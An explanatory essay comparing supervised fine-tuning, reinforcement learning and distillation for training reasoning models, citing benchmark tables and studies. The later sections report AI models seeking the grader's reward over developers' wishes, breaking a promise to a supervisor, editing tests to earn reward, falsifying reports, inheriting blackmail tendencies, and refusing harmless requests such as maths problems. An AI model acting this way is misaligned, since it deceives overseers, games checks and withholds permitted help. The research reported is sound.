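Suppose right solutions earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each token in the right solutions gets a weight of +1.73, and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

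### The same base model, trained both ways

DeepSeek then tested both approaches on a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems. It trained another with SFT alone, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

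| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The model trained on a teacher's solutions did better on every test than the model trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME, a single answer from the first model was right more often than a majority vote over 64 answers from the second.

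However, one copy learned from complete solutions by a model with 671 billion parameters, while the other received only grades on its own attempts. Because the help was so unequal, the result is strong evidence for using a good teacher when one is available, but weak evidence about how the two losses compare.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Yet reinforcement learning worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialised in maths. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version. The base model predates OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the gain can't simply have come from reasoning transcripts in its pretraining data.

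Neither row of the table shows the best its method can do. DeepSeek expected a substantial gain from adding reinforcement learning after SFT on R1's solutions, but didn't try it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 83.8 on AIME 2024 for another 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, after a short SFT stage and reinforcement learning. That score can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because Qwen3-32B had a newer base model and its SFT solutions came from an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

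### How many solutions does imitation need?

Much of the gain may require far fewer than 800,000 examples. Qin and Springenberg's plain SFT run used 1,000. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as many, scored about the same on MATH500, 1.5 points higher on GPQA and 16 points higher on AIME 2024, or about five more problems out of 30. The comparison is rough because Qin and Springenberg started from an instruct model, but it suggests that a small set of examples can teach a capable model to reason at length, and that the larger set helps mainly with the hardest problems.

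*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* found a similar effect of selection with students of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. For nearly every student, SFT on 519 solutions to problems that the teacher always got right matched or beat SFT on 10,897 randomly chosen correct solutions. The smaller set also contained the solutions to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, so the result may not be due only to the easy problems.

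These scores are modest by current standards. In May 2025, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 73.8 on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, and the largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7. The test is too easy for the strongest models of 2026, so the results are mainly useful for understanding how smaller models learn.

### Grading the student's own solutions

A student that imitates complete solutions practises only on the teacher's partial work. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a text unlike any in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by applying the teacher's knowledge to the student's writing:

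1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the solution without writing one. At each position, it calculates how likely it would consider every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.
4. The updated student writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, a common form of the loss is

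$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A version that uses less compute scores only the tokens the student chose, giving each one the weight $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$. Suppose a problem asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$, which is 14. The student correctly writes $6x+2$ but then answers 16. If both models assign the same probability to each token of $6x+2$, those tokens get a weight of zero. If the student gave "16" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, its weight is about −3.9. GRPO would give the correct derivative the same negative weight as the wrong answer.

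*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this difference to explain why distillation is efficient. A verdict gives a fixed amount of information per solution, while token-level grading gives more as the solution gets longer. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, since both models can easily predict many of the tokens. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which 1% of the tokens recovered much of the benefit.

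The Qwen team measured the savings on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already imitated solutions from larger Qwen3 models. From that checkpoint, they trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only maths and programming prompts. The numbers in brackets are the percentage of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | GPU-hours | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
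|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of teachers' solutions | – | 42.0 | 92.4 | 55.6 | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) |
| Then reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 52.9 | 94.8 | 61.3 | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) |
| Then on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 60.3 | 97.0 | 63.3 | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |

On-policy distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the computation. Reinforcement learning still added 12.6 points on AIME 2024, so it could improve the model beyond what imitating the teachers had achieved.

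The Qwen team also conclude from the numbers in brackets that distillation expands the range of problems the student can solve, while reinforcement learning doesn't. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give good answers more often when it could already produce them. But each AIME has 30 problems, so the improvement from distillation is one extra problem on each test.

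The experiment did not test more SFT on the teachers' solutions, so it shows that a teacher's grades work better than a checker's verdicts, but not that they work better than further imitation of the same teacher. The 1,800 hours also exclude the teacher's training.

### When a stronger teacher gives worse results

In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a GRPO-trained teacher than from another teacher that scored higher on benchmarks. At the start of training, the GRPO teacher's likely tokens overlapped more with the student's. The other teacher's overlap eventually caught up, but the student it trained still performed worse.

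*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the same student, but its most capable teacher failed even though it had also been trained with GRPO, so GRPO training alone doesn't make a teacher suitable. Teachers were more likely to succeed when their token weights separated the student's right solutions from its wrong ones. A teacher may penalize a correct solution because it would have used a different method, and training then moves the student away from a method that works.

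The teacher's grades can also be misleading when the student's text is bad enough. If a student starts repeating a sentence, the teacher may predict another repetition because that is the most likely continuation. The two models' predictions then match almost perfectly, so the loss barely penalizes the repetition. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls this failure "degenerate agreement". In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), training with larger teachers stalled while the student still differed considerably from them.

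It seems to matter more that the training solutions come from the student than that they are recent. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* argues that training on a fixed set of the student's solutions is often better than continually sampling new ones, and lists studies in which freshly sampled solutions grew longer, fell into repeated self-correction or never ended. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that somewhat old samples did no harm in maths.

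A mismatch between teacher and student can also make ordinary imitation less effective. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students often learn better from short reasoning by a smaller teacher than from long reasoning by a large one. A brief trial with the actual student is therefore a better guide to choosing a teacher than the teacher's benchmark scores.

### A model that teaches itself

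A model can act as its own teacher if the teacher copy has information that the student copy lacks. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the student the problem and the teacher the problem with a reference solution. In the derivative example, the teacher would be given the steps leading to 14. The student writes a solution, and the teacher grades the solution's tokens as in on-policy distillation. They call this on-policy self-distillation (OPSD).

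With Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD outperformed GRPO on all the maths benchmarks after the same number of steps, although its solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to 16,000. GRPO was handicapped in this test because, within 100 steps, more than half of its batches contained only groups with identical rewards, which gave no training signal. OPSD also outperformed using SFT to train on the reference solutions.

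OPSD needs no larger model during training, but it still needs good solutions, often written by a stronger model. It is better understood as another way to use demonstrations, much like RLSR, which rewarded the student's answers for resembling them. The two copies of the model differed most in wording rather than mathematics, so Zhao and colleagues capped the influence of each difference.

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), takes the extra information from the model's own attempts. If a program crashes, the model uses the error message, such as a division by zero on line 73, to reassess every token it wrote. If the only feedback is right or wrong, the model compares a failed attempt with a successful one from the same batch. SDPO needs neither a stronger model nor a reference solution.

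On recent LiveCodeBench problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. With only right-or-wrong feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with GRPO's 66.6%. Most of that lead came from one case, chemistry with OLMo 3 7B, where SDPO scored 80.0 and GRPO 56.7. Without that case, the lead was about one point, and GRPO scored higher in three of the other nine comparisons. The evidence that SDPO improves on GRPO is therefore stronger when the feedback explains what went wrong.

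Such feedback can also help before the model has solved a problem. On very hard programming questions, SDPO needed only a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. An error message can partly make up for a model's low chance of producing a correct solution, provided the model is capable enough to interpret it.

However, a model can get closer to matching a better-informed copy without solving more problems. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) points out that both methods minimise a difference between probability distributions instead of maximising the success rate. For example, a copy that has seen the answer might favour jumping straight to it, but the student has to work it out. *VASPO* (2026) cites studies that found failures in models that reason at length and at points where the informed copy's guidance was unreliable.

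### Reusing the teacher's practice attempts

A teacher model produces many graded solutions during reinforcement learning. Developers usually discard these and have the trained teacher write new ones for student models. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* tests whether students can be trained on the original solutions instead. Its main teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generated 239,592 solutions during reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems.

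The table gives accuracy on MATH500. The columns for saved attempts use attempts chosen at random. In the last column, the student first imitates the 519 solutions to problems the teacher always solved, then trains with DPO on 10,378 problems the teacher sometimes failed. For each problem, the researchers selected the right and wrong attempts that the teacher gave the highest probability, because students tended to give the same attempts high probability.

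| Student | Before training | SFT on new solutions | SFT on saved solutions | DPO on saved pairs | Selected: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 51.0 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 17.1 |

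DPO beat both kinds of SFT for the first three students but fell behind for the two with the lowest support. With the selected pairs, the SFT warm start raised Gemma's score from 4.3 to 17.1.

The warm start prevents a collapse, but DPO is still not a good choice for Gemma. Plain SFT on random saved solutions scored slightly higher, at 18.6, and SFT on new solutions from the finished teacher scored 23.2. A student that writes so differently from its teacher apparently gains more from further imitation than from comparing right and wrong solutions.

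Across two maths teachers and five benchmarks, the two-stage recipe finished 0.37 points behind SFT on new solutions, which could be chance. In programming it was 0.89 points ahead. The researchers trained each model only once and picked the maths checkpoints by their MATH500 scores, so small gaps mean little. The reduction in generation is more certain. For the main maths teacher, the recipe avoided generating 58.3 million tokens, and the same archive of attempts can be used to train any number of students. But only the teacher's developer has this archive unless the developer shares it.

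### Someone has to train the teacher

The compute comparisons that favour distillation leave out training the teacher, which takes the most compute. DeepSeek had to train R1 with reinforcement learning before R1 could produce solutions for students to copy, and the largest Qwen3 model also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Distillation can still save a lot of compute when one teacher serves many students, and the Qwen team used it for six smaller models. But a developer trying to build the best model in the world has no stronger teacher to copy, which Hübotter and colleagues give as a reason for developing SDPO.

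DeepSeek draws a similar conclusion from its own comparison. It recommends distillation as an economical and effective method for small models, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, below R1's 79.8.

A student can occasionally outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored higher on a set of logic puzzles than its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student scored below the teacher. The result is evidence against the teacher's performance being a fixed ceiling, but it still depended on reinforcement learning, because the teacher had first been trained on those puzzles with GRPO.

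### How developers combine the two

Developers of large reasoning models say that SFT and reinforcement learning serve different purposes. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT on a few thousand examples, then reinforcement learning, then a broader round of SFT, then more reinforcement learning. It says that reinforcement learning lets a model discover ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain, while SFT is crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.

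A comparison of R1-Zero with R1 supports this division. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. R1's full recipe added only 1.9 points on AIME 2024 but raised IFEval from 46.6 to 83.3 and length-controlled AlpacaEval from 24.7 to 87.6. SFT doesn't account for all of the chat gains, because the last stage also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training with them could lead the model to exploit them.

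The Qwen team kept the first SFT stage of their largest models short to avoid limiting later gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on just 3,995 problems then raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. A second SFT stage taught the models to answer without long reasoning. To preserve the models' reasoning abilities, the team filled the reasoning half of that stage's data with filtered solutions from the model they had just trained. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. Over these last two stages, Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME 2024, which the team accepted in exchange for a more versatile model.

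For small models, the same team replaced most of this process with imitation followed by on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for its small models that handle images, along with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning has remained a large undertaking in 2026. According to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Nvidia's public recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes a 178-step run that produced about 1.46 million attempts. However, the detailed accounts from DeepSeek and Qwen date from 2025, and developers of the strongest current models may divide training differently between imitation and reinforcement learning.

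## Which method shapes a model's values, and what risks does each carry?

The experiments so far mostly measured what a model can do. Developers also need to know which training stage determines the opinions a model expresses and its behavior when its instructions, training rewards and developers' wishes conflict.

### How stances change during training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training, using 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular checkpoints, a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The average probabilities for each topic gave the model's stance on it. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement.

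They first ran SFT on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed its probability of a neutral answer.

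The models picked up the leanings of their training data, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the probabilities of supportive, neutral and opposing answers, in that order.

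| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

The paper describes this as minimal or no drift, which seems too strong. SimPO made answers on immigration more supportive by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did. All nine results also show a move away from neutrality. But WildChat produced a larger change than any of these, so the evidence still supports the claim that SFT had more influence.

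### Preference pairs that disagree about values

The small changes could come from the preference data or from the algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues classified the answers in both preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances, differing mostly in style, length or tone. Training on such pairs can hardly change a model's stances.

To test the algorithms on a clearer signal, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset always labeled the supportive answer as preferred, and the other reversed the labels. With supportive answers preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. With opposing answers preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition,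 and PPO lowered its support by 0.02.

At the start of training, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight. This contradicts Bhatia and colleagues' suggestion that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference policy already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective offers a simpler explanation of why the result depends on the SFT model's starting stance. Leaving neutral answers aside, suppose an SFT model supports a policy nine times as often as it opposes it, and preference training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by nine. If the pairs favour support, the model's support rises from 90% to 99%. If they favour opposition, the same amount of training only lowers its support to 50%.

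Ordinary preference training therefore changed opinions so little because its pairs differed little in values. When the pairs did differ in values, DPO changed opinions a great deal. The algorithm then determines how much of that difference the model learns. The evidence on PPO is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its stability to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But the new pairs contained few if any neutral answers, so the reward model had little basis for scoring the neutral answers the policy wrote.

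A test on much larger models supports the same conclusion. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version had only SFT after pretraining, while the other was the released model, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly when facing ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, and they cheated at similar rates on a programming task. The team warns against extending these results to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

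Even for Gemini, the result shows only which stage is enough to produce these properties. The answers used for SFT may come from a teacher that learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, as R1 did before its answers were used to teach mathematics to student models. The same team suggests deliberately giving a teacher the desired behaviour first, then passing it on through SFT.

### Optimising against a flawed judge

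Reinforcement learning carries the risk that a policy will find answers the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this develops. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers and trained a second, proxy reward model on those labels. They then optimised answers against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

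The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and by 55 further training has wiped out the entire gain. A developer who sees only the proxy score may not notice, because that score can keep rising.

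Training with the SFT loss doesn't prevent over-optimisation if a reward model chooses the training data. The 2022 experiments also found over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Filtered imitation selects its demonstrations in much the same way.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length, which AI judges tend to overvalue, did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

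More preference data might delay the peak, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many more labels would be needed. SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations avoids this failure because it has no score to exploit, although the model will still copy any faults in the demonstrations.

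### Learning what the grader wants

A more capable model might learn to predict what its grader rewards and choose its actions accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

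1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like single quotation marks and users double ones. The other party was either users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
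3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

If the copies' styles follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is giving the grader more weight than it gives users. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume users like it too. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

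Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other party. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

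Another test put honesty in conflict with completing a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

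In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The gap widened in the same way in a test where the model could falsify a report.

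Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating had a stronger effect. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks in which editing the tests could earn a reward. When choosing between two ways of writing a Python list, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained model by 86. Similar training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

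The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. It includes no comparison with SFT, so the results don't show that imitation prevents reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues used SFT to create their grader-pleasing model. They collected examples of a model following the grader, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the result. So a student can learn the tendency by imitation if the teacher already has it.

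### Style without competence

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the best-known early warning about imitation, concerned models' abilities. It studied open models trained on answers collected from systems such as ChatGPT. Projects including Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala had reported successful imitation, but according to the survey *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), the 2023 paper found that the benefits did not extend to factual accuracy or problem solving. A student model can learn an expert's confident writing style more easily than the expert's knowledge.

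The warning now applies to fewer cases. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned from R1's worked solutions and solved most AIME problems, which requires much more than copying a style. Current base models are far stronger than those of 2023, and worked solutions show a student how to reach an answer. Facts missing from both the base model and the demonstrations remain a problem. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models still copied the length of a teacher's reasoning without gaining much from it.

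Tests with known answers are a better check than model judges on whether a student has learned more than its teacher's style. A judge's scores can obscure the difference, as when GPT-4o rated an 8-billion-parameter student slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Imitation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the training answers. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and use SFT to train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite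 animal.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original finding applied when teacher and student shared a base model. The proposed reason is that they then start with the same parameters. The change that gives the teacher a preference for cats also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its parameters partly in the same direction, so it acquires some of the preference. In a different base model, the same numbers would generally correspond to a different parameter change.

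*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition, reporting no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, an OLMo student trained on numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training.

However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found weaker transfer between different models. The study compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

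| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

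A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The models in these tests were small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen student's rate of choosing wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only to 12.9% when they left that prompt out. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo, however, obtained it when they updated all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA.

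On-policy samples don't prevent this kind of transfer if a teacher grades every token. Tang, Anand and Paulo had students write ordinary text, removed passages that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, and trained the students to match the teacher's token probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that never appeared in the text. A program that only marks answers right or wrong has no such preferences to pass on.

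Developers might try to remove unwanted traits by filtering the demonstrations. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student inherited that model's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to commit blackmail in a contrived test. The student acquired neither tendency when trained on the answers from OLMo's own dataset.

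For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. Evidently, the student can still infer the behaviour from the remaining data after the bad demonstrations are deleted, whereas good demonstrations teach it a different behaviour.

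The team doubts that this is subliminal learning, partly because the two Gemini models started from different parameters. The transfers between different models weaken that argument, but the Gemini answers were also much richer than lists of numbers, so milder versions of the behaviour in the remaining answers could be enough to teach it.

### Which method works better for safety training?

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. They trained two reasoning models on the prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset, using SFT on STAR-1's answers in one arm and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model in the other. They also ran SFT on SafeChain, another safety dataset. AttaQ scores the harmlessness of answers to hostile questions, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses prohibited requests.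 Higher scores are safer on both, and each table cell gives the AttaQ score first.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37, 0.26 | 0.73, 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37, 0.25 | 0.49, 0.29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76, 0.59 | 0.78, 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning improved safety the most, but for the DeepSeek model, SFT on STAR-1 achieved 95% of reinforcement learning's gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. For Qwen3-8B, it achieved just over 60% on both. The choice of demonstrations mattered more than the choice between the two methods, since SFT on SafeChain didn't make the DeepSeek model safer and made Qwen3-8B much less safe. Jia and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so part of any gain could come from the model refusing too readily.

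Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, measured both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a short round of SFT, then continued with more SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same prompts and the same amount of computation. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, and tested the models with four kinds of attack and with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

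GRPO gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, while SFT and DPO responded little to changes in the mix of prompts. In one attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to try to get the target model to comply. When answers kept the required reasoning format, the GRPO model resisted 94% of these attempts and the SFT model 73%.

The demonstrations may explain part of this gap. They came from DeepSeek-R1, and Kim and colleagues don't describe filtering them for safety, whereas GRPO training used a safety score for every answer to a harmful prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with SFT on carefully checked refusals. Like the comparison by Jia and colleagues, it also tests refusals rather than honesty.

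Safe answers don't guarantee safe reasoning, either. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that PPO and GRPO made models' final answers safe but left harmful material in the reasoning before them. Its method also rewards models for including an explicit safety assessment in their reasoning.

Both approaches can produce models that refuse too much. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone, its reasoning collapsed and it refused harmless requests as well. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness prevented this.

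In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with SFT. Training a model to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video can also teach it to refuse ordinary requests about making videos. They took a Llama 3 model with no existing safeguards and trained it on refusals mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The model then refused 96% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems.

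Replacing the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests reduced that figure to 1%. The model also became somewhat easier to attack. On one benchmark, harmful requests succeeded 8.0% of the time instead of 1.4%. Before any safety training, they had succeeded 85.7% of the time.
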